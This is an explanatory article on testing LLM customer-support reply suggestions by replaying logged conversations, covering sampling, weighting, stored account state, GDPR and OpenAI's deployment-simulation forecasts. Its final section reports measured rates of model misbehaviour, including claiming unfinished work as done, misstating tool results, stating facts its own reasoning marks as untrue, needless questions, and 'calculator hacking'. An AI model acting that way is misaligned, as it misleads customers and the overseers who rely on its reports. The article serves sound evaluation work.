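# Testing LLM reply suggestions before release with reusable sets of real conversations

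## What a reply suggestion is and how a new version reaches customers

Companies that support customers by chat, email or messaging use large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write replies. Each of these replies is called a reply suggestion, or suggestion for short. Some companies show it as a draft to a human agent, who can send it, edit it or discard it. Others send it straight to the customer automatically. In both cases, the company often changes the system that writes the suggestions by moving to a newer model, editing the instructions or adding help articles. Any of these changes can improve some replies and make others worse. Testing before release means running the changed system on past conversations and examining its replies before customers rely on it.

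### How a suggestion comes about

The model has no built-in knowledge of a customer's order or this month's returns policy, so the surrounding software supplies this information in a prompt. The software assembles this long text for each reply, and the model generates a continuation. The prompt usually contains the conversation so far, instructions about tone and policy, passages from the company's help articles, and customer data such as an order status. It may also describe tools the model can call, for example to look up a parcel or issue a refund.

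Salesforce's *Test Your Way to Smarter Service Replies Using Prompt Builder*, an undated guide for administrators, describes the extra step needed to add help articles to the prompt. One template drafts a reply from the chat history alone and also produces a search query. A "grounded" template passes such a query to a retriever, which fetches matching passages, and the template inserts them into the prompt. A reply can therefore be wrong even when the model restates the passages accurately, for example if the retriever fetched last year's policy.

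For this reason, a test covers a whole version, which consists of the model, instructions, knowledge sources, tools and settings. Testing the model alone makes little sense. The live version is the one customers get now, and the candidate is the one a team proposes to replace it with.

### What gets through when a reply is wrong

If the software sends replies automatically, every mistake reaches a customer. If the model can call tools, it may also take a wrong action, such as refunding the wrong order. Some products have a person check actions as well as replies. Webex's *Test and monitor Real-Time Assist performance*, the documentation for a contact-centre assistant, distinguishes moderated actions, whose fields the human agent can edit before submission, from unmoderated ones.

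Agents who check drafts before approving them may still miss many errors. Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine, where doctors approve LLM drafts of replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with drafts attached. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The study was small, and support agents may do better or worse than doctors, but it gives no reason to assume that human approval catches most errors.

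*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of LLM-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those before sending. Editing a draft is evidently different from catching its errors, and many of the edits may concern length and tone. Editing also takes time. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), errors and superfluous detail in drafts can leave physicians with more editing to do.

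Agent approval therefore makes a release less risky, but the new version still needs testing. In draft mode, agents miss some of a bad version's errors and spend time dealing with the rest. If agents missed two thirds of errors, as the physicians did, and a candidate wrote 30 extra wrong drafts, 20 of them would still reach customers.

### From vetted lists to free text

Early suggestion systems avoided much of this problem because they did not write new text. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a feature of Google's Inbox email app that offered three short replies from a fixed set for the user to tap. Google's software grouped frequent, anonymised sentences by meaning, and human raters checked whether sentences belonged in their groups. A neural network then picked the most likely replies for each incoming email. A separate network, which needed less computation,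 decided whether to show suggestions, and they appeared for about 11% of messages. The feature assisted with 10% of all mobile replies in the app. Google was already testing changes on a subset of accounts. In one test, switching off the component that kept the three replies different in meaning reduced the click-through rate by about 7.5% in relative terms.

*Beyond "How may I help you?"* (Wan and Chen, 2019) describes an Airbnb system closer to today's support tools. It was designed to suggest questions for live-chat agents to ask while investigating a problem, such as whether the customer is using the app or the website. Software extracted candidate questions from old chats, and content experts reviewed them, leaving 71 questions in around 400 wordings. A model then ranked the questions based on the conversation so far and suggested the top three.

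The test used about 20,000 past conversations, some of them held back from training. It compared the model's top three suggestions with what the human agent asked next. In rounds where the agent asked one of the 71 questions, the suggestions included about 69% of the agent's questions. A plain list of the most common questions for that type of issue included 63%. This is an early form of replay, which means generating new replies to old conversations and comparing them with the old replies or another standard. A weakness of this test is that its score rewards agreement with past agents whether or not they asked the right question.

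LLM drafts replaced suggestions chosen from a fixed list of replies. An editor can read 400 wordings in an afternoon, but nobody can read in advance every reply an LLM might write. Reviewers now have to check the version of the system that writes the replies instead of approving each wording.

Some deployments also dropped the step that decided whether to suggest a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed logs from 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system, where the software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages received no response. The staff used 19.4% of drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% with refinements to the instructions. The study is observational, so other causes may have contributed, but if the refinements caused the rise, careless wording could presumably reduce use by a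 similar amount.

### Why a one-line edit needs a full test

In ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to the refund code does not affect the delivery code. Parts of a prompt cannot be isolated in this way because current LLMs are transformers, which compute interactions between pieces of text across the whole prompt. A "Refunds" heading helps the person who maintains the instructions, but it does not prevent the text beneath it from affecting replies on other topics. If someone adds "keep refund replies short", that line is also in the prompt when a customer asks about a late parcel.

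*Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) measured the effect on a working system that scores how well a candidate's CV fits a job. Lin and Liu added one irrelevant job category to a shared rules file and ran 12 job descriptions three times each, with and without it. The fit score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 0.17 on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31), which changed none of the system's recommendations. Two other edits, an unrelated 200-line block about recipes and a reshuffle of the formatting, produced no detectable shift. The evidence for interference is therefore limited to a small effect in one system using one model.

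Some prompt changes have larger effects. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small open models and counted how many of 30 cases per task passed every automatic check. With Qwen 2.5, passes rose from 4 to 22 for extracting structured data from text but fell from 26 to 9 for answering questions with citations to the source. With Llama 3, the same rules raised passes on the citation task slightly, from 19 to 22. The cases were partly synthetic, each ran once, and the citation checks looked only for markers and expected words, so the exact figures will not transfer to a large commercial model. But a fall of 17 cases in 30 is far more than noise. The difference between the two models also suggests that instructions tested on one model may not have the same effect on another.

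Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a commercial case, though it involves a coding assistant rather than customer support. In April 2026, the company added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, which are cases that the live version gets right and the candidate gets wrong. After users complained about quality, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the new instruction on 20 April, four days after shipping it, and said it would run a broad suite of evaluations for every future change to these instructions.

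Anthropic tested its change, but the tests did not cover the area where the damage occurred. A support team takes the same risk if it edits its refund instructions and then tests only refund questions.

### How teams test in fact

Many teams test far less than that. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build LLM products, for 45 to 60 minutes each, between February and May 2025. The interviewees worked at organizations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies, in fields including healthcare, law and education. Most used models from outside providers instead of training their own, which is also usual for customer support teams.

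Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks," typing in some questions and judging the answers by feel. Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 worked with subject experts. Thirteen had tried some form of automated testing, but only three used a language model to score outputs. Eleven were trying to make their improvised checks reusable, and most of them had not got as far as they wanted. An earlier study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues found a similar reliance on people, with 76.6% of testing effort going into manual work.

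Seventeen of the 19 participants struggled to act on their results. Sometimes the result was too vague. One tester found a chatbot patronising, and the team could not tell whether to change its tone, its persona or the length of its answers. Precise results could also be unhelpful, because a low score could come from the instructions, the model, the retriever or a combination. One participant had asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness (how far an answer rests on the retrieved documents), and whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, but nobody answered.

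Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to open-ended text, where standard metrics miss much of what matters. Their defense seems right for discovering what can go wrong, but it is much less convincing for comparing two versions, because a tester who asks different questions each time has to compare the new replies with a memory of the old ones. A fixed set of conversations solves this problem, and a pass mark agreed beforehand would have settled the argument about 0.5. Neither identifies the cause of a bad result. To find it, the interviewers recommend changing one thing at a time and logging the change, the date, the effect and the decision to keep or revert it.

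The study relies on what people said they do, and recruiting through professional networks probably favoured people who already care about evaluation. Practices may also have changed since early 2025.

### The path of a change

A more disciplined team takes a candidate through these steps in order:

1. The team builds a test set, a fixed and versioned collection of test cases, each of which joins a prefix (a logged conversation cut off just after a customer message) to the data the system could see at that moment and the standard for judging a reply.
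2. In the replay, the candidate writes a new reply to every prefix.
3. Scoring rates those replies for accuracy and policy compliance, with the help of human reviewers, automatic checks and often a judge, which is a language model with written criteria to score against.
4. A gate, a numerical or human condition that the team sets beforehand, determines whether the candidate goes further.
5. During a shadow run the candidate answers current traffic, but no customer sees its replies.
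6. A canary gives the candidate to a small share of customers while the team watches for harm.
7. With full release, the candidate becomes the live version for everyone.
8. If it does harm during the canary or afterwards, a rollback returns traffic to the earlier version.

Vendor tools cover parts of this. Salesforce has administrators paste in a transcript, preview the reply and read it as a customer would, so a person scores a replay of a single case. Webex offers a simulated chat before release, a log of the articles used for each suggestion, and a version history that lets a team restore an earlier configuration.

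A hypothetical shop handles 40,000 support conversations a week, and 10% of them, or 4,000, concern refunds. Version 12 of its reply suggestion system is live. Version 13, the candidate to replace it, has a new model and rewritten refund instructions. The team examines one reply per conversation.

The rewrite concerns refunds, but the new model also suggests replies in the other 36,000 conversations a week, so testing version 13 on refund conversations alone is not enough. If version 13 gave a worse reply in 1% of all conversations, that would affect 40 refund conversations and 360 others each week. Because the shop changed both the model and the instructions, a bad score on refunds could come from either change or from the two together. The team can separate the two effects before any customer is involved by replaying one more bundle, the new model with version 12's instructions.

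## Building a test set from logged conversations

When the shop builds a test set to compare version 12 with version 13, most of the work is choosing which conversations to include and what information to keep with each one. Several of these choices change the measured error rate.

### Selecting and cleaning the conversations

The team first picks a period and a channel. Whole weeks are safer than scattered days, because customers may ask different things on a Monday than on a Saturday. The weeks should also resemble those after release, since early January probably brings far more returns than May. Emails tend to be longer than chat messages and to raise several questions at once, so a test set of emails is weak evidence of how well suggestions work in chat. If suggestions appear in both channels, the team samples each in proportion to its traffic.

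The next step is to remove broken records. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US retailer Lowe's prepares about 50,000 chatbot records a day for scoring. The software drops records with an empty prompt, an empty response, a missing user or conversation identifier, or a malformed timestamp. It gives each remaining record a permanent identifier so that engineers can rescore it without creating a duplicate. A team building a test set could do the same but keep records with empty responses, because an empty response may mean that the live version failed, and the customer's message is still a good prompt for the candidate.

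The team also removes conversations it is not allowed to use, such as those of customers who have objected, and conversations unsuitable for testing, such as chats from staff test accounts. Such rules can remove most of the log. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, loaded 1,477 commercial conversations for an experiment on chatbots and kept 544. The rules excluded long contexts, languages other than English, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, among other things. They suited that experiment, but in a shop's log the same rules might remove conversations about payment disputes. The team should count how many conversations each rule removes, and on which subjects.

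If an export contains the same ticket twice, the second copy should go. But if 300 customers ask "where is my order?" in one week, those are 300 real conversations, and keeping only one would make the sample more varied, and probably harder, than the shop's work. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, removed duplicates and templated conversations from a test set for an assistant at Meta. That suits their aim of finding differences between models, but not estimating an everyday error rate.

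Heavy users can distort a sample too. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT models. The most common task was writing stories in a plain random sample, but explaining things in a sample with one conversation per IP address. A trader who contacts the shop 40 times a week belongs in the sample at that frequency, but those 40 cases contain less information than 40 cases from different customers would, and the team should allow for this when it calculates the uncertainty.

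### Cutting each conversation at a customer message

Each prefix includes earlier messages from both the agent and the customer. The team removes everything after the cut because the reply actually sent would reveal the answer.

Each test case should include the messages before the customer's last one, because a question like "Which one would you choose?" can't be answered without knowing the options. Tannenbaum had a model answer the final message of 180 conversations twice, once with the whole conversation and once without it. A second model judged whether the difference between the answers could change what the user does. After weighting, it could in 44.7% of cases (95% interval 34% to 56%). When the model had a summary of the earlier messages, of at most 160 words, 30.8% of its answers still differed materially from those based on the full conversation. Both figures probably overstate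 the effect of lost context, since the model wrote each answer only once and two answers to an identical prompt can also differ. Even so, the test should give the model the conversation exactly as the live system does, including summarising old messages if the live system does.

The choice of message also matters, because the last one is often "thanks, that's all", which tests very little. Li and colleagues had a language model read each complete conversation, rate how much the next reply could affect the user's progress, and cut at the most critical message. This predicted the results of live experiments hardly any better than cutting at the last message (an average error of 1.97 against 2.02), although the two sets also differed in size and content. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the rating model reads the whole conversation, it may choose messages that look important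 only in hindsight.

Choosing messages at random is better for measuring an everyday error rate. The shop randomly picks one message per conversation from those that version 12 would have suggested a reply to. Every conversation then counts equally, however long it is. If the shop wanted the error rate per reply, it would need to give a conversation with eight such messages eight times the weight of a conversation with one. Li and colleagues left out single-message conversations because these offer no choice of where to cut. A support team should keep them, since one reply may settle a simple question.

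### Storing the data as they stood

Suppose a customer asked on 3 March where a parcel was. The order system showed it in transit, due on 5 March, and the right reply was to say so. When the team replays the conversation in April, version 13 looks up the order and gets "delivered on 5 March", so it suggests telling the customer that the parcel has arrived. A reviewer who compares this with the old reply marks it wrong, although it matches the data that version 13 received.

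Missing state can also hide errors. If the customer asked for a refund in March and the agent granted it, the account now shows the refund, so the candidate can confirm it without working out whether the customer was entitled to one. If the shop has since cut its return period from 30 days to 14, a reply that was correct under the old rule looks like a mistake. The date matters too, because many prompts include today's date and the model uses it to work out whether a return is late.

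Langfuse's *Customer support chatbot*, an invented example from a company that sells logging software, shows what a useful record contains. In the example, a customer cannot add a colleague to a workspace. The log holds the customer's message, the draft reply, three similar tickets, two help articles and the result of an account lookup, which shows that all ten seats are in use. Without the lookup result, a reviewer could not tell whether the draft was correct in giving the seat limit as the cause.

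A log of what the live version looked up is still not enough to test a different version. Version 13 may search the help articles with different words and find other passages, or check a delivery address that version 12 never requested. The shop therefore needs a dated copy of the whole article collection and of everything in the customer's record that any version could have looked up at the time of the message. During the replay, a stand-in for the order system answers lookups from that record. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated conversations. Its software saves the complete state, including tools and memory, just before each user turn, so that a new run starts with the effects of earlier actions.

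Help articles are a special case because they are part of each version. If the candidate differs only in its model and instructions, as version 13 does, both versions should search the same dated copy of the articles. If the candidate has new articles, it should search those, and someone must check whether they change what counts as a correct reply.

A team that has not stored the account data as it stood during each conversation cannot fully recover it. Order systems often keep timestamps, so a person can rebuild some cases by hand. The team could instead test only questions that need no account data, but this would leave out much of what customers ask a shop. It is better to start saving the data now and build the test set a few weeks later.

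### Choosing the cases

A uniform sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a direct estimate of the error rate in everyday traffic. The shop draws 1,200 conversations this way. About 120 concern refunds, since refunds are 10% of traffic.

A sample with 120 refund cases is too small to test a change that rewrites the refund instructions. If a version fails 30% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. A uniform sample can miss rarer subjects entirely. A subject that comes up in one conversation in 1,000, perhaps a charge for someone else's order, still occurs 40 times a week, but a uniform sample of 1,200 conversations has a 30% chance of containing no example of it.

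The shop therefore adds 600 refund conversations, drawn at random from all refund conversations, which brings the total to 720 and the margin to about 3 points. Version 13 gives these results:

| Subject | Share of traffic | Test cases | Failures | Failure rate | Implied failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 10% | 720 | 216 | 30% | 1,200 |
| Everything else | 90% | 1,080 | 84 | 7.8% | 2,800 |

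Pooling the cases gives 300 failures in 1,800, or 16.7%. This overstates the rate customers would experience, because refunds make up 40% of the test set but only 10% of the traffic. Weighting each subject's failure rate by its share of traffic gives the correct estimate: 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 7.8% = 3% + 7% = 10%.

The mistake can also reverse a comparison. Another version might fail 252 of the refund cases and 54 of the others. Its pooled failure rate of 17.0% would make it look slightly worse than version 13, although its weighted rate of 8.0% is clearly better.

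Tannenbaum's study, for example, drew 90 conversations from a commercial collection with 544 eligible ones and 90 from a public collection with 1,384. Without weights, 53.3% of answers changed materially when the model lacked the earlier messages. Weighting the two collections by their true sizes lowered the figure to 44.7%.

Weights correct the average only if the extra cases are a random sample of their subject. If someone picks 600 refund conversations because they look difficult, the 30% describes difficult refunds, and no weight will turn it into the rate for refunds in general. Choosing cases this way can still help a team compare versions. Li and colleagues ranked about 5,000 logged cases by how much a good reply would matter in them, then checked how well test sets of various sizes predicted which changes had affected user engagement in live experiments. With 100 cases, the ranked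 set scored 66.3 out of 100, while random sets of the same size averaged 32.4. The gap was 2.9 points at 1,000 cases and zero at 5,000, where both sets contained every case. The analysis was exploratory and looked at engagement rather than correctness, but it suggests that careful selection helps mainly when a team can test only a few cases, for example because people must read every reply.

Past failures are a third source of test cases. When an agent reports that version 12 promised a refund on a non-returnable item, the team turns that conversation into a test case and runs it on every later candidate. Langfuse recommends the same for drafts that agents edited heavily. These cases need a separate score. They were chosen because version 12 failed them, so pooling them with the other cases would make version 12 look worse than it is and almost any candidate look like an improvement. They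 are useful for showing which old mistakes a candidate repeats.

The log lacks situations that have not happened yet, such as a product recall. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation company Forum AI describes combining real questions with expert-written ones and filling the remaining gaps with synthetic ones. It aims to keep 65% of its test set fixed from one round to the next and refreshes the rest, so the set also goes out of date more slowly. Invented cases have no share of traffic, so the shop should report them separately too.

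### Deciding what counts as a right reply

The easiest standard to obtain is the reply that the human agent sent, since the log already contains it, but it is also the weakest. The agent may have rushed, missed a question or misremembered the policy, and a candidate that answers correctly then scores lower. Airbnb's early test of suggested questions had this weakness. If agents already work with drafts, their replies may also be lightly edited copies of version 12's suggestions, which raises the live version's score and penalises a candidate for wording things differently.

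An expert can correct the old reply instead. This removes known mistakes but takes time, and a single ideal answer still implies that only one wording is right. Many questions also have several right actions. If a lamp arrives broken, the shop may be equally willing to send a replacement or give a refund, so the test case should include an acceptable reply of each kind.

A list of required and forbidden points handles this variety better. If a customer wants to return shoes after 20 days under a 30-day policy, a reply must confirm that the return is possible and explain how to get a label. It must not promise a refund by a particular date or ask for card details. Any wording that meets these conditions passes. The list takes thought to write and can omit something important, such as a rule against rudeness. But the team can tell what went wrong from a failed point, and can't from a low similarity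 to an old reply. For the 1,200 everyday cases, the shop could write a general list for each subject and add a few points to each case from the stored account data.

Some logs contain an outcome that is more reliable than any reply. *DQA* (2026) uses 150 anonymised IT support cases, each with the root cause that staff eventually found. A system does well if it steers the user towards that cause, however it phrases its questions. A supervisor's later reversal of a refund decision provides similar evidence. A customer's failure to write back is much weaker evidence, because the customer may have been satisfied or may have given up.

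Experts will disagree about some cases. At Forum AI, a senior expert settles each disputed label, and the team revises a criterion's wording if experts keep disagreeing about it. Where the experts differ for good reasons, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. A support team could instead mark both replies as acceptable, which seems more honest when the policy allows either. A team can detect disagreement only if at least two people label some of the same cases. Kumar M and colleagues had four annotators label 12,980 records but collected only one label for each, so they cannot tell from the labels where the annotators would have disagreed.

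### Labels from agents at work

Expert time is scarce, and Airbnb tried to collect labels from agents during their normal work. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot with 40 agents who served US customers in a messaging channel where replies are due within hours. The agents labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each. For every case the system showed two suggested replies, and the agent gave four kinds of label:

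1. which of the two replies was better, and by how much;
2. whether the agent adopted the suggestion, with reasons in free text;
3. whether each article behind the suggestion was relevant;
4. which knowledge was missing, such as a policy the agent relied on but the system had not found.

Human reviewers and a language model then checked whether the labels matched what the agent had sent. They caught agents who marked one reply as better but used the other, or who marked a policy as irrelevant but then followed it. Compared with Airbnb's earlier method, in which people labelled old logs in separate tools, agreement rose from 44% to 92% on article relevance and from 64% to 83% on preferences.

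Airbnb used the labels mainly to retrain its models, which it could now do in weeks instead of three months. The gains were as follows:

| Measure | Original models | Retrained on offline labels | Retrained on agents' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant articles among the top 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
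| Overlap with the sources that people cited (0 to 1) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Agents' adoption of suggestions also rose by 4.5%. The gains over models retrained on offline labels are roughly a third to three fifths as large as the gains over the original models. The test cases came from the agents' own labels, which may favour models trained on the same kind of labels, and the company was evaluating its own short, English-only pilot.

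For a test set, the label for missing knowledge is probably the most valuable, because it identifies the articles and data that a case must include. In a further experiment with about 2,000 cases, it was also the only label for which delay made a real difference. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of these labels when agents gave them during the conversation and with 63.9% when agents gave them afterwards. Preferences are less useful, since the better of two replies may still be wrong. When Airbnb trained a model on the clearly preferred replies alone, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap with human citations fell from 0.123 to 0.109. The overlap rose to 0.137 when Airbnb used only the preferred replies that agents had also adopted.

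### Conversations missing from the log

Even a uniform sample covers only what the log contains, and the gaps are rarely random. A team that builds its set from resolved tickets, as in Langfuse's example, may miss customers who gave up. Customers who opted out of data use are rightly excluded. Many tools record only text, so a conversation about a photo of a cracked screen is either missing or impossible to follow. If the live version passes difficult questions to a human, a log of its suggestions contains none of those questions, although version 13 may try to answer them.

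Most of these gaps make a candidate look better than it is. The shop measured a 10% failure rate for version 13. If one conversation in ten is missing and version 13 would fail 40% of the missing ones, its true failure rate is 13%.

The shop can fill some gaps simply by sampling from all incoming messages instead of from resolved tickets or logged suggestions, which brings back abandoned conversations and those that went to humans. For groups that are present but too rare, Zhao and colleagues propose weighting as future work. If customers of one kind are half as likely to receive a label, each labelled case counts double. Weighting can't help a group with no cases. For photos, the shop must save the attachments from now on or state that its 10% applies only to text conversations. It should not try to recover customers who opted out, but it can count them by subject and trust the result less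 where their share is high.

### Personal data in the test set

Support conversations contain names, addresses, order numbers and sometimes health information, such as an illness that delayed a return. For customers in the European Union, the governing law is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR. It requires personal data to be collected for specified purposes and, in the wording that the Carter Center reproduces, "not further processed in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Because customers wrote to get help, the shop has to show that testing is compatible with running its customer service, and its privacy notice should mention the testing. If the shop relies on consent, which is one of several legal grounds that the GDPR accepts, customers can withdraw it at any time. ISW Legal's *Principles relating to processing of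 personal data* also lists data minimisation, which here means storing only the fields that a reply could need and leaving out others, such as the customer's date of birth.

The usual safeguard is pseudonymisation, in which software replaces each name with a code and the team keeps the key elsewhere. This reduces the harm of a leak, but data protection law still applies. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), data that someone can link back to a person with additional information remain personal. The EDPB (European Data Protection Board) brings together the national regulators. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), an online retailer sends extracts of its customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers and the agency works on its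 behalf, the records are personal data for both. An outside firm that labels the shop's test cases is in much the same position. Under the guidelines, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data also counts entirely as personal data unless the company handles the anonymous part separately.

These rules may still change. Consultation on the guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a narrower definition of personal data, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed in October to keep the current one. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position. The shop should assume that its test set is personal data.

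Automatic tools do not reliably remove personal details from logged conversations. The publishers of WildChat had already run a rule-based tool over their conversations when Mireshghallah and colleagues applied a second detector to samples, which flagged personal information in more than 70% of queries. That figure overstates the danger, because most of the detections were names of people and organisations, some of them probably fictional, and the detector mistook some program code for web addresses. But they also found email addresses of real people and one real passport number. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive matters, such as drug use, that a search for names and numbers does not catch. Better detectors have appeared since, but *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) advises against relying on its new detector alone.

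Clean text can also reveal a lot about its writer. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in four countries and removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts. A language model still inferred these volunteers' country with a score of 0.86, their gender with 0.76 and their age group with 0.51, where 1 is perfect. A single support conversation is much shorter than months of chat history and presumably reveals less. But a complaint about a wedding dress that reached a small town a day late could identify the bride to anyone who lives there.

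Crude redaction can also spoil the test. If the software blanks out an order number, the candidate cannot look up the order. If it changes dates at random, a return after 20 days may become a return after 50, which changes the right reply. Consistent invented values work better. The same false order number appears in the conversation and the stored record, and all dates, including the replay date, move by the same number of days.

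The GDPR requires the shop to tell customers how long it will keep their data, or how it decides this, and a team that reuses a test set for years can easily exceed that period. According to the EDPB, making an anonymous copy does not contribute to storage limitation if the original is kept. Each test case should therefore have an expiry date. To keep a past failure as a permanent check, the shop can write a new conversation with the same difficulty and an invented customer, then delete the real one.

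Customers may also ask the shop to erase their data. To comply, the team must find every test case that belongs to the customer, which is a good reason to keep the key to the codes. It then deletes the prefix, the stored account data, the reference reply and each version's generated replies, which may repeat the customer's name. The test set gets a new version number, and the team recalculates the results of versions 12 and 13 on the remaining cases so that both scores come from the same conversations.

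## Replaying past conversations through a new version

When the shop replayed its 1,800 test cases, version 13 had a weighted failure rate of 10%. The team wants to use this figure, which comes from old conversations, to forecast how often version 13 will be wrong once it is live. The forecast will be off if customers start asking different things, or if the replay gives version 13 different inputs from those it would receive in service. After release, the shop can measure the forecast's error by scoring a fresh sample of version 13's live suggestions in the same way.

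OpenAI has published a detailed comparison of this kind. It covers most of what can go wrong with a replay, although OpenAI was assessing its own method and the misbehaviour it counted is far rarer than a shop's wrong answers.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI announced in June 2026. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. During that period, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

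To forecast how a new model would behave, the researchers cut conversations with an earlier model at random user messages and had the new model write only the next reply. Software searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet. For each of 20 known kinds, a judge scored the new reply against fixed criteria. After the release, the researchers applied the same criteria to real replies from the new model and compared the two rates of misbehaviour.

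Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine mostly concern dishonest conduct, and several would matter in customer support. One is claiming to have completed work that the model has not done, as when a suggestion says "I've issued your refund" but no refund was issued. Another is falsely telling the user that work is going on in the background.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The researchers also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. Because they sampled messages, their rates are per reply, whereas the shop's 10% is per conversation.

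### How close the forecasts came

The simplest thing to know before a release is whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with a test OpenAI already used, a set of hard prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The hard prompts covered nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 of these 13 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27, the replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

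Part of the gap comes from extremist content, which accounted for three of the hard prompts' six misses. No model failed any hard prompt on this topic, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without that category, the replay scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts 7, a smaller lead than the headline figures suggest. Hard test sets have this weakness in general, because a set that every version passes cannot reveal that a problem is growing.

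Predicting the actual rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Some forecasts were much worse. These are the figures for GPT-5.4 in six categories, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
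|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have completed work it has not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Asking needless questions instead of finishing | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, false statements about tools became three times as common, and the replay's forecast was nearly exact. The largest error is in the last row, where the replay underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and acts as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

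They also compared the replay with a forecast that every rate would stay where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not significantly better on average (p = 0.66). If neither forecast were really better, an average advantage at least this large would occur with probability 0.66, so the result is no evidence that the replay is the better forecast. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which made the no-change forecast very hard to beat.

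The replay did better in categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of 11. OpenAI reasonably emphasises these categories because they matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. A forecast of no change is also bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed. For the shop, that forecast is version 12's failure rate, which needs no replay. It would probably be the better guide if version 13 differed only in a corrected typing error. With a new model and rewritten refund instructions, there are more changes for the replay to detect.

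### Forecasts written down in advance

A team that sees the outcome first can easily adjust its method until the forecast looks good. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and planned statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

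They then found two mistakes. A programming error had made the hard-prompt forecasts worse than they should have been. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the no-change forecast look worse. Correcting the mistakes removed much of the replay's advantage:

| Stage | p-value against "no change" | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
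| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, real rates still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

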